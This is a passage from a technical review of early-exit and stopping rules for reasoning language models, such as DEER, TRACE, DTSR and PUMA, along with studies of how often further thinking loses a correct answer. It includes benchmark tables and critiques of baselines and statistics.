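The 2026 comparisons of built-in modes show a similar pattern to the prefill experiments. Qwen3-8B's thinking mode needed a fairly generous token cap just to match its non-thinking mode on GSM8K, while unlimited thinking nearly tripled Qwen-3.8-Flash's success rate on *Sanzaru*'s harder cooperative tasks. The large losses from skipping thinking on hard tasks are therefore unlikely to be just an effect of the unfamiliar format. Qwen3-14B's drop from 70.0% to 26.7% on AIME 2024 also supports this, because Qwen3 was trained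 to answer after an empty thinking block, which is close to the NoThinking format.

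## Stopping early when a trial answer looks certain

Unlike NoThinking, which handles every question the same way, early exit varies the length of thinking according to how each response develops. Most later studies compare their early-exit rules with Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning (DEER), which Yang and colleagues introduced in April 2025. Yang's team reports that DEER shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses by 38% and raised its average accuracy on five tests from 64.2% to 69.2%.

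### How DEER decides when to stop

Like budget forcing, DEER relies on the word "Wait", but it uses the word as a cue to stop.

1. The model thinks normally until it produces "Wait", which often marks the end of one line of thought.
2. The software replaces the word with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a short trial answer.
3. The software computes a confidence score from the token probabilities in that answer.
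4. If the score is above 0.95, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its solution. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model goes on thinking.

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and each p is the probability of the most likely token at one position in that answer. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the score is 0.953 and the thinking ends. If the last probability is 0.88, the score is 0.945 and the thinking continues.

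The threshold is more lenient for long answers. A three-token answer that averages 0.95 per token has an overall probability of 86%, while a 20-token answer with the same average has one of 36%.

In one of the paper's examples, a question gives three corners of a parallelogram, (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), and asks for x + y, where (x, y) is the fourth corner and x is greater than 7. The model's first attempt gives x = 6, which breaks the condition, and the trial answer has a confidence of 0.73. The second trial answer, 10, has a confidence of 0.53. On the third attempt, the model finds the corner (8, 9). The trial answer, 17, has a confidence of 0.9993, so the software ends the thinking there.

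### Correct answers partway through

Before building DEER, Yang and colleagues checked whether models reach correct answers well before they stop. They let R1-Distill-Qwen-14B finish its responses, divided the thinking into chunks at words such as "Wait", and kept the responses with more than five chunks. They cut each response after 20% to 90% of its chunks and made the model answer.

On AIME 2024, about 75% of the problems had at least one point where cutting off the thinking led to a correct answer, and 36.7% had one in the first half of the thinking. On MATH-500, 60.8% of the originally correct responses were still correct when the model had only the first 20% of its reasoning chunks, compared with 35.1% on GPQA Diamond.

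The MATH-500 result is good evidence of verbose overthinking, since a model is very unlikely to guess the answer to a competition problem. The GPQA result is weaker evidence, because random guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

The model answered three AIME problems correctly only when the researchers cut its thinking short. But each problem had several forced answers and only one full-length answer, so stopping early had more chances to produce a correct one. A fair control would have sampled several answers after the full thinking phase.

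Wrong answers were most likely to become right when the reasoning was cut off at 40% of its chunks on MATH-500 and at 50% on GPQA Diamond. Yang and colleagues concluded that no fixed fraction would suit every question, so DEER sets a stopping point for each response.

### Results by model

The table shows accuracy with ordinary thinking and with DEER. The last column gives the average length with DEER as a share of the ordinary length.

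| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Average | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.6% → 90.6% | 87.4% → 89.8% | 78.8% → 85.0% | 41.7% → 49.2% | 23.7% → 31.3% | 64.2% → 69.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.1% → 95.3% | 93.8% → 94.0% | 95.0% → 95.0% | 70.0% → 76.7% | 60.1% → 57.6% | 82.8% → 83.7% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.7% → 96.3% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 92.5% → 95.0% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 63.1% → 64.1% | 82.6% → 84.0% | 80.9% |

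Only the 7-billion-parameter model improved on every test. Qwen3-14B's average gain of 0.9 points came from two extra AIME problems. Its average over the other four tests fell by half a point, mostly because it got five fewer questions right on GPQA Diamond. QwQ-32B solved one more problem on AMC and one more on AIME.

The paper's main text describes four samples per problem on the small tests, but its appendix describes greedy decoding with one sample. All eight AMC and AIME scores in the table for Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B correspond to whole numbers of problems, so they probably come from single runs, like SmartSwitch's scores.

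DEER's reductions in response length are more convincing than its gains in accuracy. On three programming tests, it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to a fifth of their usual length, while average accuracy went from 47.7% to 48.0%. Two larger models in the same family kept their accuracy with responses about a third of the usual length. When Yang and colleagues ran the full DeepSeek-R1 on AIME and MATH-500, DEER caused one extra error on each test.

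### Unfinished answers in the baseline

The 7-billion-parameter model's largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, where its score with ordinary thinking was below the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek published a score of 49.1% for the same model. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues measured 49.0% in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), and Guan, Li and colleagues measured 51.8% in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026). DEER's 31.3% improves on a faulty baseline and is still about 18 points below the model's normal score.

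Yang and colleagues stopped every response at 16,384 tokens. Their ordinary responses on GPQA averaged 10,247 tokens. If the responses that finished averaged 5,000, about 46% of all responses must have hit the limit. If half of the finished responses were correct and the unfinished ones had no answer, the score would be 27%, close to the reported 23.7%. This calculation is rough, but it shows that unfinished answers could account for most of the shortfall.

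The limit was probably not the only cause. Guan and colleagues allowed twice as many tokens, yet the thinking phases in their experiments averaged only 6,280. Greedy decoding may explain the difference. In its report on R1, DeepSeek warned that greedy decoding makes long outputs more repetitive, and a response stuck in a loop continues until it reaches the token limit. DeepSeek evaluated its models with sampling instead.

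An early exit can rescue such a response by forcing an answer before the loop begins. In the paper's example from MATH-500, the model reaches the correct answer in its first reasoning step with or without DEER. DEER stops it there. Without DEER, the model tries a second approach, gets a different result, and keeps checking the two against each other until it runs out of tokens without giving a final answer.

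Two other results fit this explanation. DEER improved R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy most when the token limit was tight. Other interventions also helped the 7-billion-parameter model. Stating a token limit in the prompt raised its average accuracy to 67.1%, an increase more than half as large as DEER's. On MATH-500, that prompt left the average length almost unchanged, but the model got nine more questions right. Like TIP's large gain on programming problems, this improvement suggests that the baseline was low.

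The same problem may affect the AIME 2024 results. DEER scored 49.2%, below the 53.5% that Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured for the same model with ordinary thinking and a similar token limit.

The experiment lacks a simple control in which the model thinks until it is almost out of tokens and is then forced to answer. A cap of this kind accounted for s1-32B's whole gain on MATH-500. Without this control, we can't tell how much of DEER's gain came from choosing a good moment to stop and how much came from stopping at all.

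QwQ-32B's baseline on MATH-500 is also doubtful, because it duplicates Qwen3-14B's. *When Is Thinking Enough?* reports an average of 4,503 tokens for Qwen3-14B on that test, so the shared figure of 4,508 probably belongs to Qwen3-14B. If so, QwQ-32B's real baseline on MATH-500 is unknown, and so is DEER's effect on its performance there.

### Other signals for stopping

Dynasor prompts the model for an answer at fixed intervals and ends the thinking when three answers in a row are the same. This rule always requires some extra thinking, because the model has to repeat a correct answer twice before it can stop. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Dynasor shortened responses by only 7% to 16% on average. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 68.2%, nearly as much as DEER did, but both gains were measured from the same low baseline.

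Three methods from 2026 combine signals or replace confidence with another one.

**TRACE.** Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, combine agreement with confidence. The software collects a trial answer after each of the last five reasoning steps. The score of a candidate answer is

S = α × (share of the five steps that gave this answer) + (1 − α) × (average confidence when it appeared)

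Thinking ends when the best score exceeds 0.8. With α = 0.7, an answer that appears in four of the five steps with an average confidence of 0.95 scores 0.845, which is enough, while one that appears in three steps with the same confidence scores 0.705. An answer that appears in only one step scores 0.44 even with complete confidence, so one confident guess cannot end the thinking.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* describes Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning (DTSR), which needs no trial answer and so can also work on open-ended questions. After the model writes a word such as "Wait", the software gives the question and the reasoning so far to the same model in a fresh prompt, to score from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer. The software ends the thinking only if the score is 100. Checks are at least 64 tokens apart to save computation.

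**PUMA**, a method from Min and colleagues, detects when reasoning has started to repeat itself. They trained a small separate model to compare each reasoning step with the one before it. When a step adds little new, PUMA requests a trial answer, and it does so again at the next repetitive step. It ends the thinking if the two answers agree, the first has a confidence above 0.98, and the second's confidence is not much lower. A fallback rule stops long responses that repeat themselves without passing these checks. PUMA leaves the reasoning model's weights unchanged but requires training the detector.

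All three studies also ran DEER. The table shows each study's average accuracy. The studies averaged over different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study's method | Model | Ordinary thinking | Dynasor | DEER | Study's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 77.3% | 76.3% | 79.3% |
| TRACE | Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 73.9% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| TRACE | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 80.7% |
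| TRACE | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.7% | 61.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| DTSR | Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | not tested | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| DTSR | Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | not tested | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| DTSR | Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | not tested | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| PUMA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| PUMA | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3% | 58.3% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| PUMA | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.5% |

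DEER scored below ordinary thinking in all ten rows, by 0.1 to 7.1 points. As in the retests of TIP, the researchers were testing a competitor to their own methods. But even R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gained 5 points in the original paper, gained nothing in Min and colleagues' tests, where its GPQA baseline was sound.

TRACE used 21% to 30% fewer tokens and lost 1.2 to 2.0 points on the mathematics averages. DTSR used 29% to 35% fewer tokens and changed accuracy by −0.9, +0.4 and −0.1 points. Both papers describe their methods as saving tokens with little loss of accuracy, which fairly describes these results.

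PUMA is the only one of the three methods that raises average accuracy for every model in the table, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Those gains depend heavily on AIME 2024, where the three models each solved one to three more problems. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which have hundreds of questions each, accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Min and colleagues describe their scores as averages over three random seeds, but every AIME score in their main table corresponds to a whole number of problems, and an average over three seeds would do so only about a third of the time. PUMA's saving of 26.2% across five models is better supported than any improvement in accuracy.

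Stopping when trial answers agree can greatly reduce accuracy if the rule is too easy to satisfy. Min and colleagues also tested a method that stops as soon as consecutive trial answers match. It cut Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's token use by 91%, but average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%.

### Confident wrong answers

DEER's confidence score measures how predictable the trial answer is, given the text so far. If the model has just written that x is 6, it will probably repeat 6 when prompted for an answer, whether or not the algebra was right. A high score therefore shows that the model has settled on an answer for the moment, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

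Yang and colleagues report that with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, DEER ended 87.6% of responses early, and 93.4% of those were correct. About 29 of the roughly 438 early exits therefore had wrong answers despite confidence above 0.95. These made up more than half of the method's roughly 52 errors. The model might have missed many of those questions anyway, and overall accuracy was one point higher than with ordinary thinking.

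Li, He and colleagues found the signal much less reliable on harder problems. On four mathematics tests, including two years of AIME, R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 44% accuracy with a stopping rule based on a single confidence score, compared with 55% with full reasoning. Many wrong intermediate answers from Qwen3-8B had high confidence scores, so no threshold could separate them cleanly from correct ones.

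Losses like these also show that the later part of a thinking phase is sometimes useful, because in some responses the model would have corrected a confident mistake if the software had let it continue.

Agreement across steps filters out brief spikes in confidence, but it does not help when the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They found that combining the two signals worked at least as well as either alone, especially on hard tests.

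*When Is Thinking Enough?* examines overconfidence in Qwen3 models. For these models, DEER's code requires both a high confidence score and that the model produce the end-of-thinking marker by itself right after the trial answer. The algorithm Yang and colleagues published does not include the second condition. The paper tests each condition separately on MATH-500. Using confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, and using the marker alone was better. Some of DEER's success with Qwen3 may therefore come from a stopping behaviour that the model learned in training.

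DTSR's self-assessment has a similar weakness, because the model is judging its own work. Accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers accepted scores below 100. In one programming example, the model gave its reasoning a score of 90 while it was still unfinished and 100 at the next check. Asking for the score in a fresh prompt gave 95.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 94.2% when the researchers asked in the middle of the model's thinking. The difference is only four questions, but the fresh prompt also made responses about 30% shorter.

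Confidence scores also vary between models. Yang and colleagues found that thresholds from 0.90 to 0.97 worked about equally well on MATH-500 and a programming test, but they had to lower the threshold for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B because its confidence scores were consistently low.

### Comparison with ideal stopping points

Comparing a method with ordinary thinking shows whether it helped, but not how much room for improvement remains. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues estimated the best result that several kinds of stopping rule could achieve if it were known in advance which answers were correct.

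The researchers used six reasoning models and 963 questions from AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Each model produced 16 chains of thought per question, or 92,448 in total. They cut every chain at intervals of about 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers from each cut. This gave an estimate of accuracy at each possible stopping point along the same chain.

For each average token budget, they then calculated which stopping points would give the highest accuracy. Plotting these accuracies against the budget gives a Pareto frontier, a curve on which accuracy cannot rise without using more tokens. They drew one curve for each of three strategies. Accuracy with full thinking was 72.3%.

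| Strategy | What the rule can choose | Share of full thinking budget needed to match full accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | No thinking or full thinking for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Fixed budget | A token cap for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each chain | 14.2% | about 81% |

The order of the three strategies is mathematically guaranteed, because each can do everything the one above it can. The finding is the size of the gaps between them. Knowing a question's difficulty in advance allows large savings, but choosing a separate stopping point for each chain allows much larger ones, because two chains for the same question can reach the answer at very different times.

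These figures are upper bounds. The calculation uses the correct answers, which are unavailable to a real stopping rule. It also chooses and scores stopping points with the same 16 sampled answers, so a stopping point that did well by chance in those samples will look better than it is.

Guan and colleagues also adapted one published method for each strategy and tested it on questions they had set aside. For early exit they chose ThinkBrake. At the end of each step, it compares the probability of the end-of-thinking marker with that of the most likely alternative, and stops when the gap is small enough. All three methods fell short of their frontiers. Some shortfall was inevitable because closing part of the gap would require knowing the answer, and the comparison does not show how much of the rest a better rule could recover. They did not test DEER.

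The comparison counts only the thinking tokens that a method keeps, not the computation used to decide when to stop. That computation can be large for methods that request many trial answers. Min and colleagues included the trial-answer tokens in their totals and found that DEER used about four times as many tokens as ordinary thinking when they ran Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on GPQA Diamond. Running time can also increase even when responses get shorter. Yang and colleagues found that DEER cut running time by 28% to 40%, but in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, it raised the average time per MATH-500 question from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, even though responses were 42% shorter. The paper attributes the slowdown partly to DEER's software, which waited for a whole batch of responses to reach a stopping point before checking any of them.

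## How often further thinking loses a correct answer

Early exit can raise accuracy only by preventing harmful overthinking, in which further thinking loses a correct answer. The rate of such losses therefore limits the possible gain, and two studies from 2026 give very different estimates of that limit. In June, Caldarella and colleagues reported that stopping every chain of thought at its first correct answer would raise accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. In November, Zhou, Rong and Lin, in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, put the gain at 1.8 points for one model and 2.5 for another.

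Both figures come from oracle stopping, in which the researchers use the correct answer to choose where to stop each chain. This helps only chains that are correct at some point but end wrong, so the accuracy gain equals the share of such chains.

### The answer now and the answer later

Suppose the software interrupts a model's chain of reasoning partway through. Let a be the chance that the model is correct if forced to answer at that point, and b the chance that its final answer is correct if it continues. Zhou and colleagues call a the commitment and b the verdict. Stopping changes expected accuracy by a − b, so it helps only when a is greater than b.

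The probability that a chain will end correct, b, is not enough to decide whether to stop it early. The decision also depends on how likely a forced answer is to be correct now. In one example, two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correct, but a forced answer now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping raises expected accuracy by 25 points on the first chain and lowers it by 25 points on the second. Some researchers train small classifiers to predict whether a chain will end correct, but these estimate only b.

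Tracking b as the chain grows does not help either, because b already accounts for everything the model might write next. Suppose b is 60%, and the next paragraph is equally likely to raise it to 80% or lower it to 40%. The average is still 60%. An accurate forecast of the final result does not predictably rise or fall, even when further thinking does harm (mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale). The chance a can predictably rise or fall. At the end of the chain, the current answer is the final answer, so a equals b. Therefore, a − b is the total amount by which a is expected to fall between now and the end.

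### An answer after every step

Caldarella and colleagues mainly tested five models that reason about images, on six sets of questions. They let the model finish its chain of reasoning, split it into steps at the line breaks, and cut it off after each step. At every cut, they added a sentence worded as if the model had found the answer, and then made the model give one. They also forced an answer before the first step. They repeated the experiment with two models on text-only questions.

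| Model and test | No thinking | Full thinking | Oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM, AI2D (science diagrams) | 82.9% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| VL-Rethinker, AI2D | 82.4% | 83.6% | 90.7% |
| R1-VL, MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

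For the image models, the average gain from oracle stopping was larger than the gain from training them to reason. This comparison favors oracle stopping, which uses the correct answers to decide when to stop.

The AI2D rows show that an oracle can raise accuracy even when thinking does no harm on average. DualMind-VLM was about as accurate before thinking as after it. The oracle counts a question as solved if any of the forced answers is correct, so two equally accurate attempts produce a gain if they fail on different questions. This resembles pass@k, with one attempt for every step of the chain. Caldarella and colleagues criticize pass@k as a measure of difficulty because it depends on how the answers are sampled, but their oracle has a similar weakness.

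The 33-point gains on AIME probably rest on very few problems. Qwen3's AIME scores are all multiples of one twelfth, and InternS1's are all multiples of one eighteenth. Neither pattern fits a single run on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. If the scores come from 12 and 18 problems, the gains amount to four more correct answers for Qwen3 and six more for InternS1.

### Fresh continuations from 379 points

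Zhou and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to generate one chain for each MATH-500 problem, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain, ended the thinking phase in the copy and forced an answer, while the original chain continued. In 379 chains, at least one forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens was correct. They then sampled four new continuations from the first such point in each of these chains.

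Of these continuations, 96.4% ended with a correct answer. The forced answer had been correct at every point, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). Only 379 of the 500 chains had such a point, so stopping at all of them would raise accuracy on the whole test by about 2.7 percentage points.

The researchers selected the points without looking at how the original chains ended. Selecting only chains that had failed would exaggerate how often further thinking loses a correct answer. Twelve of the 379 original chains had lost their correct answer. New continuations from the points in those 12 chains kept it 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other points.

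Losses were concentrated in a few problems. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and two or more lost it at only 13. The researchers also generated eight new chains for each of the 367 problems at Levels 3 to 5. Of these 2,936 chains, 100 (3.4%) had a correct answer in the first 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these cases. If every problem had the same risk, none would be expected to fail this way in five or more of its eight chains, but five problems did.

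In 249 of the same chains, the model had no correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens but ended with a correct answer. Chains that gained a correct answer through later thinking therefore outnumbered those that lost one by about two and a half to one.

These larger samples also give a better estimate of the oracle's gain than the oracle test, which found gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points. That test used 110 held-out chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 80 from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Only two chains in each set lost a correct answer, and those two account for the whole gain. The intervals are therefore wide, from 0 to 4.5 points for the smaller model and from 0 to 6.2 for the larger. The 3.4% rate across 2,936 chains implies a ceiling of at least about three points for the smaller model, somewhat above the two points the paper emphasizes but still far below 10.

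### A misleading hint

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence, worded as the model's own, that reports an error and gives a specific wrong answer. Where possible, they used a wrong answer the model had produced for that problem in another run.

When forced to answer immediately after the hint, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the inserted wrong answer 64.4% of the time. When it went on thinking, it ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint. In the earlier terms, a fell sharply while b hardly changed. A stopping rule that acted on the current answer would have stopped right after the hint, when the answer was usually wrong but further thinking would usually have corrected it.

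The researchers also tried a vaguer sentence, which said an earlier step was wrong and the solution needed redoing but named no other answer. With this sentence, forced answers were correct 91.7% of the time and continuations ended correct 95.8% of the time, about the same as without it. A single prompt to reconsider therefore did little harm to this model's accuracy on problems it had already solved.

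The hint is a weaker test of whether the model can recover from its own mistakes. It gives a wrong answer without any argument, so the model can find the error by redoing the work. When a model abandons a correct answer on its own, it normally writes several steps in support of the new one, and those steps may make the error harder to correct.

### Why accuracy falls among longer chains

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of thinking tokens, using only the chains still running at each length. These curves tend to fall, but chains that finish early are more often correct, so accuracy among the rest can fall even if no answer gets worse. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that long thinking spoils answers.

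Suppose ten chains are still running at 2,000 tokens, and forced answers from seven of them are correct. Four chains then finish, all with correct answers, which leaves six chains with three correct answers. By 2,500 tokens, one of the six has corrected its answer, so four of the six are correct. The curve falls from 70% to 67%, even though no chain has lost a correct answer.

To separate the two effects, compare the remaining chains with themselves. Their accuracy rose from 50% to 67%, a gain of 17 points from changed answers. At 2,000 tokens, these six chains were 50% correct while the full group was 70% correct, a loss of 20 points from changed membership. In general,

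change in the curve = (remaining chains later − remaining chains earlier) + (remaining chains earlier − all chains earlier)

The earlier accuracy of the remaining chains appears once with each sign and cancels, so the split is exact. Zhou and colleagues call it the survivorship decomposition. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 367 harder problems, they applied it to four intervals between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens:

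| Tokens | Chains still running | Accuracy among them | From changed answers | From changed membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 270 | 56.7% | | |
| 2,560 | 222 | 51.8% | +3.6 | −8.5 |
| 3,072 | 192 | 50.0% | +2.1 | −3.9 |
| 3,584 | 172 | 50.6% | +3.5 | −2.9 |
| 4,096 | 151 | 48.3% | −0.7 | −1.6 |

Before rounding, accuracy on the curve fell by 8.3 points, because the chains that were still thinking improved their answers by 8.5 points but a loss of 16.8 points outweighed that gain. The interval for the improvement runs from 2.1 to 14.5 points, so it is unlikely to be noise. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a gain of 20.0 points and a loss of 24.4 produced a net fall of 4.4.

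In repeats of this analysis with four other small reasoning models and on OlympiadBench, changed answers always made a positive contribution and changed membership a negative one. The evidence is weaker for long chains. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, changed answers added 7.9 points, with an interval of −4.4 to +21.8.

A curve in Caldarella and colleagues' study probably has the same problem. It shows that after a model first reached a correct answer, the probability that it was still correct fell steeply, levelling off at about 20% after some 100 further steps. But the image models' chains averaged only about 17 steps, and roughly 87% of the chains that were ever correct also ended correct. The later part of the curve must therefore leave out chains that had already finished and describe only a small group of unusually long ones.

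Ghosal and colleagues repeatedly added "Wait" and measured accuracy on the same questions each time, so the losses they found came from answers that got worse. A change in which questions are being compared therefore can't explain every decline in accuracy with length.

### Guesses that the oracle counts as solutions

Caldarella and colleagues calculated their oracle gain over all chains, so changes in which chains are included don't affect it, but lucky guesses do. On a question with four options, five independent random guesses include the correct one 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time, while the fifth guess is right 25% of the time. If the fifth guess is the final answer, a model that guessed at random would appear to lose a correct answer on 51% of such questions.

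Successive forced answers from one chain are far from independent, so guessing would not produce a rate that high. But Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged 125 steps, and a few switches among the four options would be enough to explain a good part of its 22-point gain there.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should affect multiple-choice questions most. But among image questions for which a chain contained a correct answer, the model ended wrong on 24% of the free-form questions and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. This suggests that guessing is not the whole explanation, because a random guess at a free-form answer is seldom right.

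However, the two groups of questions also differ in difficulty. A chain can count as harmful overthinking only if it ends wrong, and few chains do so on easy multiple-choice tests. The models scored 80% to 84% on AI2D, which is multiple-choice, and about 50% on MathVerse, which includes free-form problems. The fairer comparison is the share of wrong final answers that followed a correct one. For three of the models, the published scores give these shares:

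| Model | AI2D | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 23% | 22% |
| MM-Eureka | 29% | 22% |
| R1-VL | 40% | 33% |

By this measure, the multiple-choice test shows at least as much loss as the other test, which is what we would expect if the model were guessing. Asking the model the same questions in both formats would test this better.

The researchers also reran VL-Rethinker with three random seeds on MathVision, another set of mathematics problems with images. Ranking the questions by the number of steps before the first correct answer gave much the same order each time. Luck alone would not produce such similar rankings. However, questions that the model can answer without thinking would keep the rankings similar even if many of its other answers were guesses.

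Luck also affects Zhou and colleagues' 379 points. They chose the points without regard to how each chain ended, but they still used the answer key to find points where the forced answer was correct. At each of the 12 points from chains that ended wrong, they also sampled 16 forced answers. On average, 80% were correct, but at two of the points only 38% were. The model had hardly settled on the correct answer at those two points, so part of the 3.6-point loss is also luck.

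### Other reasons for the gap

Guessing cannot explain the whole difference between the studies. On the free-form image questions, 24% of the chains that were correct at some point ended wrong. In the eight-chain experiment on MATH-500, which also has free-form answers, only 4.3% did.

A model can also lose a correct answer by misreading an image, a mistake with no equivalent in text-only mathematics. Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last correct cut with the final answer in 4,842 harmful chains. Misreadings of the image accounted for 18% to 74% of the errors, depending on the model and test, and most of the rest were faulty inferences. Calculation errors were never the most common kind. In one example, the model correctly counts six bricks, then decides that two are missing on the right and answers five.

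Thinking also contributed less on some of the image tests. On AI2D, the models gained about a point or less from it, so continuing could help little and could still change a correct answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained much more from continuing. On the harder MATH-500 problems, only 30% of its answers were correct when it was forced to answer after 512 tokens, but its final accuracy was above 70%.

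How often a study forces an answer also affects how many lost correct answers it finds. Caldarella and colleagues checked after every line break, while Zhou and colleagues checked at most eight times per chain and not before the first 512 tokens. More checks can only increase the number of chains found to be correct at some point. Zhou and colleagues tested three spacings on 240 chains and found five harmful cases when checking every 1,024 tokens, five at every 512 and seven at every 256. The two additional chains had held a correct answer only briefly. Checking after every step would probably find more of these, but seven chains are too few to reliably estimate how many.

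*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, a November 2026 survey with its own experiments, reports that the rate at which models lose correct answers differs considerably between models and tests. It also finds more reversals within individual reasoning chains than random sampling of answers would produce, so guessing alone does not explain them.

### Real stopping rules against the ceiling

In both studies, ordinary stopping rules did not achieve the oracle's gain. Caldarella and colleagues stopped each chain once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps in a row. Average accuracy across their models was 66.5% with full chains, 64.3% when the rule required five steps and 63.2% when it required two. The two-step rule used 70% fewer steps than full chains.

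They also report that this rule increased harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4% with five steps and to 14.1% with two. These rates are inconsistent with the reported accuracy. Accuracy plus the rate of harmful overthinking should equal the share of chains that were ever correct. That share is 76.6% for full chains and 82.7% for chains stopped after five unchanged answers, but it should not be higher for shortened chains, which cannot contain a correct answer that the full ones lack. The loss of accuracy is better evidence against the rule.

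Zhou and colleagues replayed published stopping rules on their held-out chains, in 44 configurations for the smaller model and 21 for the larger. None raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping when two consecutive forced answers agreed cut the smaller model's tokens by 42% but lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. They checked only every 512 tokens, so the replay was not a fair test of rules designed to act after every reasoning step. They also had not saved the token probabilities, so they could not test confidence-based rules such as DEER.

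Most of these failures come from stopping too soon, often on a wrong answer that the full chain would have corrected, a pattern Min and colleagues also found. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* likewise reports that collapse after a correct answer was one of the smaller causes of failed exits in its tests. A stopping rule has to avoid premature stops and still catch the rare chains that are about to lose a correct answer, but both kinds of chain can look stable.

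### Chains that reach the token limit

The 2.5-point ceiling for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is half the average gain that Yang and colleagues reported for DEER on the same model. No practical stopping rule can beat the oracle on the same chains, so the experiments must differ in some other way.

One difference is probably the treatment of unfinished chains. Zhou and colleagues forced an answer from every chain that was unfinished at the 4,096-token limit and scored it like any other. They did this for 41% of the smaller model's chains and 37% of the larger model's. Their baseline already includes the benefit of making the model answer before its tokens run out, so the oracle's measured gain excludes that benefit.

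In an earlier version of their experiment, counting unfinished chains as wrong made further thinking look much more harmful than it was. They sampled continuations from the 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong, allowing 4,096 additional tokens and not forcing an answer at the end. Only 16% of the continuations were correct, and 76% ran out of tokens without answering. When they repeated the test with fewer tokens but forced an answer at the limit, 50% were correct.

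DEER's gain, by contrast, may include correct answers from responses that Yang and colleagues would otherwise have scored as wrong because they were unfinished. That could explain a gain above the ceiling, but there are other possible explanations. On MATH-500 alone, DEER gained 2.4 points, just under the ceiling, though it would be surprising for a real rule to achieve nearly all of an oracle's gain. The experiments also used different token limits and sampling methods, and the ceiling's interval, 0 to 6.2 points, is too wide to rule out a gain of five.

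### Harder problems and longer thinking

The November study covers only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly with short token limits. Zhou and colleagues ran one test with a limit of 16,384 tokens, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In that test, 3.3% of chains were harmful, compared with 2.5% when they cut the same chains at 4,096 tokens, a difference well within the margin of error.

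Other work suggests that models may lose correct answers more often as their reasoning gets longer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) summarizes a study of correct answers that turned wrong, in which models abandoned their approach more often as the token count rose. In over 67% of those cases, the model openly reconsidered its work before switching. Hard problems also produce longer chains, so some of this trend may come from a higher share of hard problems among the longer chains.

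AIME would be a better test of long thinking on hard problems, but neither study has enough data on it. Zhou and colleagues generated 120 chains on AIME 2024 and found none that lost a correct answer. However, 88% of the chains hit the 4,096-token limit, and only 12 reached a correct answer early enough to lose it. Finding no losses in 12 chains is compatible with a true rate as high as 25% among such chains. Caldarella and colleagues found a rate of 33% on AIME 2025 using much longer chains, but apparently from only ten lost answers across two models.

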